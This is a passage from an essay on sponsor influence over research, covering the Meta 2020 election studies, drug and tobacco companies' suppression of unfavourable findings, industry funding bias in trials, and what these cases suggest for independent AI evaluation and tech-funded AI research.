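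The academics had tried to prepare for this. They hired their own public relations team and refused to meet Meta's. Under the project's rules, Meta's executives were not supposed to see the results until a few weeks before publication, which gave them less time to pressure anyone. When Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected strongly and Meta waited, so readers could at least check his claims against the papers. But the academics had no say over the statement itself, and their independence made it more persuasive. Clegg could cite two leading journals and 17 academics whom Meta had not paid, while a press release about Meta's internal research would have convinced few people.

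### The later papers

Wagner expected some of the remaining papers to be less flattering to Meta. Clegg had promised 16 in total, but a year after the first four came out, Tech Policy Press counted only one more. The fifth was probably *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), which reports an experiment in which people stopped using the platforms before the vote.

A 2025 working paper listed on CSMaP's *US 2020 Election Study* page used the same kind of experiment to measure happiness, depression and anxiety. People who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election reported feeling 0.060 standard deviations better than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations. These effects are tiny, but the finding was unfavorable to Meta, and Meta had no power to block it.

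The advertising study's findings were more favourable to Meta. Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from some participants' feeds for six weeks, in a sample of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, more than five years after the election. Its Instagram records contained the wrong advertising information, and by the time the researchers noticed, the project had cut the links to users' identities to protect their privacy. They could recover the correct information for only 13 per cent of the Instagram participants. The error affected some descriptive tables but not the experimental results.

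The political scientist Kevin Munger sees the slow pace as part of a deeper problem. According to a summary of Munger's *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, the studies were the best of their kind, but they produced precise estimates for platforms that change too quickly for anyone to repeat the work. Facebook has changed since 2020, so a correct result from then may be of little use in 2026, and AI models change even faster.

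### What a right to publish could not fix

The contractual protections seem to have worked. There is no sign that Meta blocked a paper or changed a conclusion, and its one documented attempt to preempt the researchers, over Clegg's statement, ended when they objected. Wagner's presence also mattered, because without an observer who was free to describe it, the public would probably never have heard about the conversation over missing network data. A paper's methods section would not normally mention such a conversation.

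But the academics could publish only what they were able to find. Their rights over the text did not let them build a feature Meta didn't want, keep the algorithm from changing or request data they didn't know existed. For that, they needed either more power over Meta or a way to do the research without it.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues have since developed a method for reordering people's feeds without the platform's help, which they describe in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They tested it on X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, using a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. Showing people more or fewer of these posts changed their affective polarisation. This was the kind of new intervention that Meta had refused to let its partners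 try. Tucker, who had co-led the Meta project, co-wrote a commentary on the study. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that real-world experiments on platform features generally need the platform's collaboration, which they rarely get.

Working without permission has drawbacks. Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 participants, about a twentieth as many as the like-minded experiment, and could not see a platform's internal records. A company could also try to shut such a project down, as Facebook did with the Ad Observatory. The method depends on volunteers who can see their own feeds and let researchers alter them, so it has no equivalent for an unreleased AI model.

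## How did drug and tobacco sponsors suppress unfavourable findings?

Some drug and tobacco companies had the power to block publication of research they paid for, a power Meta did not have over its partners' papers. A few used it, leaving behind contracts, letters and court records. AI developers' agreements with evaluators contain some of the same terms.

### Betty Dong and the consent clause

Synthroid, a brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because its manufacturer claimed that rival products were not equivalent. To prove this, Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), whose earlier work had favoured the brand. Both sides expected the results to favour Synthroid, according to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial by a deputy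 editor of the medical journal JAMA.

The contract Dong signed in May 1988 made her data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. She assumed this was routine. The University of California prohibited such clauses, but it did not generally require central review of these contracts until 1993, and nobody caught this one. OpenAI's 2025 publication clause imposes much the same restriction.

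Dong's team gave patients with underactive thyroids four levothyroxine products in random order, each for at least six weeks, without knowing who was taking which. The researchers measured how much hormone reached the blood, how high it peaked and how quickly. By the end of 1990 they had found all four products equivalent. They estimated that replacing Synthroid with the others might save $356 million a year.

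Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It alleged scores of flaws, including failure to follow procedures that weren't in the protocol. Two university investigations found only minor problems, and a university memo called the company's conduct harassment. JAMA accepted the paper and scheduled it for 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it on 13 January.

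She did so because the university had changed its position. One of its lawyers had told her that such contracts had never prevented publication, but a new lawyer concluded that the clause was binding and that the university would not defend the researchers if Boots sued. Boots was negotiating the sale of its drug business, which BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion, so Boots could have claimed enormous damages. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that Boots executives invoked the clause at this point. Rennie thought the university should have asked a court whether the clause was enforceable, and he doubted that Boots would have risked the publicity of a lawsuit.

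The American Thyroid Association, which got more than 60 per cent of its commercial sponsorship from Synthroid's manufacturer, debated whether to ask the company to allow publication. The paper's senior author stayed away, partly because the clause in his contract also forbade him to discuss the work. The motion narrowly failed. Company employees had meanwhile published Dong's data without acknowledging her team. Their reanalysis concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent, and it appeared in a journal where one of the employees was an associate editor.

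The company's president, Carter Eckert, said he had "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". That is hard to believe, because Boots had inspected the work about three times a year and agreed to the statistical methods it later criticised, and its own staff thought the data worth reanalysing. Those staff reached the opposite conclusion, but it depended on a correction that Dong's team had rejected, partly because it produced negative hormone levels. Rennie did concede that although average levels of thyrotropin, an important long-term measure of thyroid function, were similar on all four products, individual patients' levels differed, which might matter to someone switching brands. Doctors could have weighed that objection if they had been able to read the paper.

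The Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute in April 1996. In November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the company, by then called Knoll, had broken the law in how it promoted Synthroid, and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll stopped opposing publication later that month, and JAMA published the paper unchanged on 16 April 1997, more than six years after Dong had sent the company her results. If her team's estimate was right, the 27-month delay from the original publication date cost patients and insurers up to $800 million, though many patients would probably have stayed on Synthroid anyway.

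### Nancy Olivieri and the threat of a lawsuit

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, was testing deferiprone in patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. The drug removes excess iron from the body. She published optimistic results in 1995, but Rennie writes that she then grew worried because iron was building up in patients' livers over two years, even though they were taking the drug as instructed.

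Thompson, Baird and Downie report in *The Olivieri Case* that Olivieri discovered an unexpected risk in 1996. When she moved to inform her patients, the manufacturer, Apotex, ended the trials early and warned her of legal action.

A sponsor can weaken a finding without censoring it by ending the trial early. The researcher keeps the results so far but cannot collect the data that would confirm or refute them, so the sponsor can go on calling the finding uncertain. An AI developer could do the same by revoking access halfway through an evaluation.

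Apotex disagreed with Olivieri's interpretation of the data. Sponsors and researchers can disagree in good faith, but their disagreement was a poor reason to keep the information from patients, who were still deciding whether to take the drug. Even if Apotex was right, the patients had an interest in knowing that their doctor thought the drug was failing.

Olivieri broke her confidentiality agreement and presented the results at a scientific meeting, although the company tried to stop her. A medical journal's supplement published an abstract in 1996, so other specialists learned of the problem far sooner than they learned of Dong's results. But Olivieri was still at risk, and on her lawyer's advice she declined to be interviewed for Rennie's 1997 editorial.

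Her institutions gave her little protection. According to the Canadian Book Review Annual, the Hospital for Sick Children relied on false testimony when it announced it would refer allegations against her to her licensing body and the University of Toronto. Apotex was negotiating a multimillion-dollar donation to the university at the time, which gave the university a reason to avoid conflict with the company but doesn't prove that the money affected its decisions.

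The Canadian Association of University Teachers set up an inquiry, which reported in October 2001, about five years after the trials ended. According to the association's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, the inquiry cleared Olivieri and faulted the hospital and university for failing to support her effectively. It also faulted Apotex for trying to prevent disclosure of the drug's risks and to discredit her. The association was not a neutral party in a dispute between an academic and a company, but the inquiry's three members worked unpaid and insisted on safeguards for their independence. The members were Thompson, Baird and Downie, so their article does not independently confirm the report.

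### James Kahn and the missing data

In September 1995, eight months after Dong withdrew her paper, UCSF made an agreement with another company, the Immune Response Corporation. James Kahn of UCSF would lead a trial of Remune, a treatment made from inactivated HIV that the company hoped would strengthen patients' immune response. Stephen Lagakos of Harvard would handle the statistics.

The trial, run at 77 medical centres, gave Remune or a placebo to 2,527 people with HIV, most of whom were also taking antiretroviral drugs. In May 1999, an independent board reviewed the interim results and found no clinical benefit. It advised the researchers to stop the trial five months early, and they agreed.

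Kahn and Lagakos still needed the data from patients' final visits, which the company held. According to UCSF (2000), the company refused to supply it unless they included extra analyses of its choosing, and it also demanded the right to approve all publications. The researchers instead used the interim data, which they estimated covered 95 per cent of the confirmed cases of disease progression.

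On 1 September 2000, the company began arbitration to stop publication and sought $7 million to $10 million in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Immune Response Shares Fall 24%*. JAMA published the paper anyway on 1 November, about 18 months after the trial stopped. This time UCSF supported its researcher, arguing that its agreements with the company protected the right to publish and filing a counterclaim for the missing data. Without that support, Kahn would have faced the claim largely alone, as Dong had feared she would.

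The company gave several reasons for objecting:

- It said the paper left out benefits seen in a subset of 250 patients. But BioCentury's *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news* reports that the paper did discuss this subset, and had found no significant differences in the amount of virus or in the immune cells that HIV attacks. Kahn said the company had used the wrong statistical test, according to Morton, in *Company, Researchers Battle Over Data Access*.
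- It said the contract entitled the researchers only to data from UCSF's own patients. If so, the company had asked Kahn to chair a national trial without any right to see most of its results.
- It said all the trial's investigators should have reviewed the manuscript first, as BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news* reports. That would normally be reasonable, but Lagakos said the researchers couldn't get the investigators' addresses from the company.

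James (2000), an outsider, made a better argument for the company in *Bitter Publication Dispute on Remune Study*, pointing out that HIV drugs had improved so much that few patients in either group were getting sicker. The researchers had expected 6 per cent of patients to progress to AIDS or death each year, but observed only 1.8 per cent, even with a broader definition of progression.

James thought the result was inconclusive and that headlines calling the treatment ineffective went too far. Rough arithmetic supports him. At 1.8 per cent a year, each group of about 1,250 patients would have had about 45 cases over two years. If Remune had prevented a quarter of them, the treated group would have had about 11 fewer cases than the placebo group. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

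This was a good reason to publish a critical response alongside the paper, but not to withhold the final data, which could only have made the result more informative. Kahn's right to publish did not give him access to that data.

### Tobacco companies' lawyers and the Council for Tobacco Research

Drug companies fund trials because they need evidence that their products work. By the end of 1953, several published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, so cigarette companies had little hope of finding favourable evidence about their products. They instead needed the question of whether smoking caused cancer to remain unsettled.

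According to Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*, tobacco companies set up a joint research body in 1954, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which closed in 1998 under a legal settlement with US states. The council told the public that it supported independent research into smoking and health, and it had a board of scientific advisers. But the companies' lawyers also chose some of the projects it funded, which were known as special projects.

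*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) traces the history of this system through internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson and its parent company. It found that scientific merit played little part in the lawyers' choices, and that the industry used the results for publicity and to divert attention from the dangers of smoking. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the US government's later fraud case against the industry, Kessler (2006) discussed the special projects alongside the lawyers' preparation of expert witnesses. Lawyers looking for a witness have good reason to fund a scientist who already doubts that smoking is the main cause of cancer.

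The sponsor's most important power here was choosing the research question. If a company pays for a sound study of how genes or stress contribute to disease, it doesn't need to interfere with the results. Even if a freedom-to-publish clause lets the scientist publish everything, the company can cite the study as evidence that the causes of cancer are complicated and that it is paying to investigate them.

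Critics made a similar complaint about later grants unconnected to the council. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* describes a Philip Morris grant of $15 million a year for 15 years to the biologist Sydney Brenner's new institute. The critics thought such grants for basic biology helped the industry spread doubt. Their complaint could be correct even if Brenner's research was excellent.

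Lawyers could also keep unwelcome results out of court. US law generally protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and material prepared for litigation, from disclosure. If lawyers commissioned or supervised a study, the company could argue that the results were protected, then release them only if they helped its case. *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) found that Brown and Williamson's lawyers had tried to bring damaging scientific documents under these protections.

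The tobacco companies argued in court that they had kept their promise to fund independent research. Judge Kessler rejected much of their defence and found that they had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her finding that they "suppressed research".

### Victor DeNoble and the nicotine paper

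Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help develop a substitute for nicotine that would affect the brain in the same way without harming the heart. To compare nicotine with possible substitutes, he tested its effects on rats. In one experiment, a rat could press a lever for an intravenous injection of nicotine, while a second lever did nothing.

The rats kept pressing for nicotine, even without the food incentives that earlier researchers had used. A drug that blocked nicotine's effects in the brain stopped them, but one that blocked its effects only in the rest of the body did not, so the rats were seeking its effect on the brain. In his sworn evidence for the government's fraud case, *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, DeNoble called nicotine a weak reinforcer in rats and said that this test alone could not prove addiction. But government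 researchers used the same basic procedure to assess whether drugs were likely to be abused.

Philip Morris approved the paper in January 1983, after a review that ended with its legal department. In July, managers told DeNoble to withdraw it. He recalls hearing that the work was sensitive and the timing wrong. By then, company lawyers had begun copying the laboratory's records, and they continued for about six months. *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper that September. In April 1984, Philip Morris closed the laboratory and ordered him to kill the animals. He says the company told him the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

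Philip Morris encouraged DeNoble to publish one study, which found that rats behaved normally when their nicotine supply stopped. This suggested that they were not physically dependent. The company refused permission to publish another study from the same laboratory, which found that rats developed tolerance and needed higher doses for the same effect. Both results were relevant to whether nicotine was addictive, so this was selective publication.

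DeNoble's confidentiality agreement had no end date. After he left Philip Morris, he asked for permission to publish, and the company refused. In 1986 he and his colleague Paul Mele submitted the paper again without permission and presented other results at conferences. The company's lawyer wrote that any further breach would "result in action being taken". DeNoble was frightened and withdrew the paper a second time. A different paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain, avoided withdrawal only because the journal had already printed it.

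The study became public in 1994, eleven years after its first withdrawal, when the head of the FDA mentioned it at a congressional hearing and Representative Henry Waxman released copies. *Psychopharmacology* published it in 2006.

The Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994) reports Philip Morris's defence. The company denied that its research had found nicotine addictive, which was defensible on a narrow reading because DeNoble himself had said the test didn't establish addiction. It said it had never sought an injunction, but it hadn't needed one because its letters were enough. It also said that all industries review employees' research and that DeNoble had once bypassed its review process, but his 1983 paper had passed that review. The company also pointed to five publications based on his nicotine research, but these don't refute a charge of selective publication.

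DeNoble was an employee, so his situation is closer to that of embedded evaluators than outside ones. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* reports that even Waxman thought the company probably had no legal duty to publish.

### How far to trust the documents

Much of this history depends on documents that the companies never meant outsiders to read. They are valuable because people wrote them at the time, often to colleagues, before they knew how the dispute would end. DeNoble could have misremembered events from twenty years earlier, but he quoted the company's threatening letters in his testimony.

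Litigation also produces one-sided material. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) described how tobacco companies approved their lawyers' recommendations for special projects, but its account appears in proposed findings, which are the government's allegations. Kessler's ruling is stronger evidence because she had heard the companies' answer. The surviving documents are not a random sample either. The Brown and Williamson papers came from an anonymous source, Congress and a former executive's private collection. According to a U.S. Department of Justice case summary, the court in 2004 partly granted the government's request for sanctions against Philip Morris for destroying or failing to preserve evidence, in a decision involving eleven executives and officers.

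The larger problem with this evidence is that it includes only cases in which suppression eventually failed. Dong's paper came out because of a newspaper and a regulator, and DeNoble's because of a regulator and Congress. Olivieri risked a lawsuit, and Kahn's university was willing to defend him. A researcher without such help, or unwilling to risk a lawsuit, might never have published. We therefore can't tell from these four cases how often suppression succeeds.

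Rennie reports a survey of about 2,100 life scientists at universities, in which nearly 20 per cent said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months. Of those 410 people, 28 per cent said they had done so to slow the spread of "undesired results", which is about 115 people, or roughly 5 per cent of everyone surveyed. The survey doesn't establish whether the scientists or their sponsors wanted the delay, and some scientists may not have admitted to it. Researchers can also look for missing findings without relying on scientists to report them, by comparing the conclusions of sponsored and independent studies.

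## Does industry sponsorship bias published conclusions?

Studies of drugs and medical devices are more likely to favour a product when its manufacturer sponsors them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, is the standard reference on this funding effect. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 in 100 sponsored studies would.

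The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. They learned almost nothing about harms, because only four papers covered them and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

Cochrane concluded that the usual checklists for bias could not account for the funding effect. Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment), but their conclusions matched their own results less often.

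The effect can be much larger when authors summarise other people's research. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined review articles published from 1980 to 1995. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, they found 106 reviews, and those by authors with tobacco industry affiliations were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so most readers could not take the funding into account.

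The figure of 88 is presumably an odds ratio, since a ratio of probabilities that large would mean that almost no independent review had reached this conclusion. If 10 per cent of independent reviews called passive smoking harmless, the odds would be 1 to 9. Odds 88 times as high are nearly 10 to 1, which would mean that about 91 per cent of industry-funded reviews called it harmless. That is still a very large difference, but it doesn't show that tobacco money changed anyone's mind. The industry may have chosen authors who already agreed with it.

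### Is sponsorship the cause?

Companies presumably spend their trial budgets on products they expect to succeed, so even a scrupulous sponsor might report more successes than a university. A count of favourable results can't separate this effect from bias. For example, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80 per cent). Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* notes that the researchers said this did not necessarily prove bias.

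Not every study finds this effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven earlier studies of surgical research. Five found a link between industry funding and positive results, and six did not.

A fairer method is to compare trials of the same treatment. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies that did this, covering 2,725 trials. It compared treatments' estimated effects in commercially funded trials with those in the other trials, using a ratio that is below 1 when the commercially funded trials showed a larger benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is consistent with commercial funding having no effect.

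But the eight studies had examined two different questions. Those that looked only at whether a company had funded the trial gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Those that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), meaning that trials the funder could influence exaggerated the benefit by about 12 per cent. On this evidence, a sponsor's control over a study matters more than its funding. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned the comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, but they called for confirmation because the result differed from earlier findings.

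*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a database of 4,936 trials and reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from about a fifth of them. This result is for commercial funding in general, so it counts somewhat against the idea that only control matters.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, outperformed Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials in the study, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer was involved.

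She also tested several explanations. Companies did test better drugs and pick weaker competitors, so simple comparisons exaggerate the effect of sponsorship, but her method removes both problems. Trials of the same drugs had similar lengths, doses and patients whoever funded them, and controlling for these made little difference. Most of the effect came from publication bias, because manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published if their own drug did well. When she added unpublished trials, the effect shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

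### How 38 successes in 74 trials became 48 in 51

Publication bias is hard to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find. Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case as a literature made up of the 5 per cent of studies that find an effect by chance.

The FDA has records of antidepressant trials that were never published, because companies must register with the agency any trial they intend to use in support of a drug, specify in advance how they will analyse it, and submit the results whatever they are. Erick Turner had reviewed drugs for the FDA before he worked on *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008). He and his colleagues obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564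 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51 per cent) positive. Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive.

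Missing trials account for about half of this gap. If the journals had published the same 51 trials but described each one as the FDA did, 37 would have been positive, or 73 per cent. The rest comes from 11 trials that the FDA had not judged positive but that the articles presented as successes. Each of these had failed on its primary outcome, the measure the company had chosen in advance as the main test. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one.

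The same two steps made the drugs look stronger. In the FDA's full data, the average benefit over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations. It was 0.37 when only the published trials were counted, and 0.41 when the journals' figures for those trials replaced the FDA's, about a third larger than in the full data. Turner and colleagues stress that every drug still beat placebo, so the literature misled doctors only about how well the drugs worked.

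The researchers said they could not tell whether companies never submitted papers on the unpublished trials or journals rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that those articles had reported. All 74 trials had industry sponsors, so the study measures how selectively companies' results were published but does not compare them with results from other sponsors.

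### Newer antidepressants

Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013 (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2022). The FDA had judged 15 positive, and journals had reported all of them accurately. Of the 15 negative trials, journals had reported 7 accurately, or 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. Six were unpublished. The other two appeared only in a joint paper, which reported a positive result after combining their data and changing the planned method for handling patients who dropped out.

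The average benefit of the newer drugs was 0.24 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. That inflation of 0.05 is half the earlier figure of 0.10, but the newer drugs had a smaller true benefit, so proportional inflation fell only from about 32 per cent to 21 per cent. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

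The improvement was more uneven than the averages suggest. The two newest drugs had no missing or misreported trials. But companies ran seven trials of vilazodone, and only the two that succeeded reached a journal, so a doctor relying on published trials would have thought the drug had never failed. A later review called the five failed trials "astonishingly unfavorable".

Turner and colleagues think new rules probably helped. Besides the journals' registration requirement, a 2007 US law required companies to register trials publicly and created a public database of results. But companies also faced lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants in this period, and the researchers accept that companies might have improved without the rules. Enforcement was weak, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

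### Bias without suppression

A sponsor can also get a favourable literature by influencing what researchers study, in which case it has no reason to hide the results.

A sponsor can bias a trial's conclusions by choosing a weak competitor. Suppose a new drug helps 55 per cent of patients, while an older one helps 60 per cent at its proper dose and 45 per cent at half that dose. A trial against the half dose will find that the new drug is better, and every number in the paper will be correct. Companies often don't test against a rival's drug at all. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with placebo, with another of the company's own products, or with the same drug at a different dose.

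The choice of outcome leaves similar room for bias. Researchers often use a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as cholesterol for heart attacks. If the surrogate is poor, a trial can succeed by its own standard without benefiting patients. Standard checks for bias may not catch either problem, because they mostly assess whether a trial answered its own question properly. This may partly explain why sponsored studies pass those checks and still favour the sponsor.

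Sponsors can shape a whole field by choosing which questions to study, a tactic tobacco companies used to divert attention from smoking. In one set of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40 per cent looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health and 10 per cent looked at highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

Sponsors don't always want a flattering answer. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that independent researchers reported larger benefits in animal studies of these heart drugs than sponsored researchers did. This may be because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials would lose a lot of money if it overestimated a drug's benefits. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies had favourable conclusions, compared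 with 21 of 28 independent ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Honest researchers and a biased field

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner argue that funding can bias a field even if it never changes what any scientist thinks. They begin with a medical disaster. In the 1970s, cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats preceded most heart attacks, and some thought that drugs to steady the heartbeat would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make irregular rhythms worse, and his group judged them by whether patients died. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

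Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published more and gained influence, and eventually scientists without industry money adopted their method. Companies had also funded Winkle, but they cancelled his contracts after he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

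Morganroth's views on method were the same before and after he took industry money. Sceptics might still suspect that the funding influenced researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which this cannot happen. It works as follows:

1. Twenty researchers compare action A, giving no treatment, with action B, giving the drug. A is better, with a true success rate *p*_A of 0.50 against a *p*_B of 0.45.
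2. Researchers use different methods, so researcher *i* observes success rates of her own. The model draws these from normal distributions centred on *p*_A and *p*_B, with variance σ². A larger σ² means more diverse methods.
3. In each round, every researcher tries whichever action she thinks is better, initially between 50 and 100 times. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, using her own data and that of the colleagues she is connected to.
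4. Industry funds researcher *i* if her method makes the drug look good enough, meaning that her success rate for B exceeds *p*_B + *T*. With *T* at 0.03, she needs a rate above 0.48. Funding lets her run *F* more trials per round.
5. Occasionally a researcher leaves. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher *k* with probability *E*_k / Σ*E*_n, where *E* is the number of trials each remaining researcher runs.

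Funding researchers whose methods favour a drug can increase both their share of the data and the chance that newcomers learn those methods. Suppose five of twenty researchers use such methods, and everyone runs 75 trials a round. The five produce a quarter of the data. If industry pays each of them to run another 100 trials, they produce 875 of 2,000, or 44 per cent, and a newcomer's chance of learning one of their methods rises by about as much. Industry can then fund the newcomers too.

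In the simulations, even modest industry funding made researchers much less likely to settle on the better action. This happened only when researchers used different methods, because otherwise industry had no reason to fund one over another. An independent funder made the problem worse if it supported the most productive researchers, since industry money had helped make them productive. The funder helped only when it ignored industry-funded trials. A freedom-to-publish clause would not help, because every researcher in the model already reports everything.

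Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the simulated industry knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out, which no real company could. In their version, industry has to learn this from results, but it still pulls the field towards the wrong answer. Allocating some funding at random seemed to counteract the bias. They also question how an independent funder could identify and ignore industry-funded work when scientists disclose their conflicts of interest so poorly.

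Both models show that selection could bias a field, but they do not measure how much of the real funding effect it causes. Selection can also combine with selective publication. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that a company can first fund methods that tend to suit it, then publicise the most favourable results.

Oostrom's findings suggest that selecting methods matters less in trials of psychiatric drugs, where sponsors' designs looked much like everyone else's. This fits the model because antidepressant trials follow international guidelines, which leaves sponsors less variety to exploit.

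### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI evaluators have no such guidelines, so a developer choosing among them has more variety to exploit than a drug company does. Suppose one evaluator spends a day trying to get past a model's safeguards and another spends two months. Even if both report honestly, the first will usually find less. A developer that keeps inviting the first evaluator will get reassuring reports without editing them, and those reports will help that evaluator recruit staff and train newcomers in its methods. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) already applies the idea of industrial selection to technology companies. Developers don't always avoid critical evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone back to METR after it criticised them.

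Selective publication is the problem that applies most directly to AI. The two antidepressant studies were possible only because the FDA had a list of trials that companies couldn't edit. No one outside the AI developers has a list of all the evaluations of their models, so outsiders can't calculate how many unfavourable ones are unpublished. Chatbot Arena was nearly an exception, because its operators knew about Meta's 27 private variants, but they did not publish the scores.

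The 2023 comparison of trials suggests that control matters more than money. If so, limits on developers' power over scope, data and redactions would be a stronger safeguard than METR's refusal of payment.

Neither the size nor the direction of the medical effects should carry over to AI evaluation. A drug company nearly always wants its trial to succeed, but an AI developer's interest depends on the test. A high score in mathematics helps sell a model, while a high score on building biological weapons could delay its release. The average effect of funding across AI evaluations might therefore be close to zero even if developers influenced both kinds of test.

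Oostrom's method would be hard to use before a model is released, because nobody can test the model without the developer's permission. After release, evaluators who had no agreement with the developer could run the same tests on the same version, and anyone could compare their results with the approved ones.

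## Has technology-company funding shaped academic research on AI?

Technology companies fund much of the academic research on AI, and researchers who have worked with them often don't disclose it in their papers. There is much less evidence that the money changes researchers' conclusions. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though critics often treat them as one. A count of grants can show that funding is common, but not that anyone hid it or wrote anything different because of it.

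### How common is the funding?

The best-known count of professors with technology-company funding comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), whose title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla used websites and CVs to check which tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

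They found that 52 per cent of the professors whose funding they could establish had taken company money. But they could not establish it for 118 of the 267, so the true share could lie anywhere in a wide range:

| Professors | Funded, where known | If none of the unknowns were funded | If all of the unknowns were funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 73% |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 74% |
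| AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 71% |

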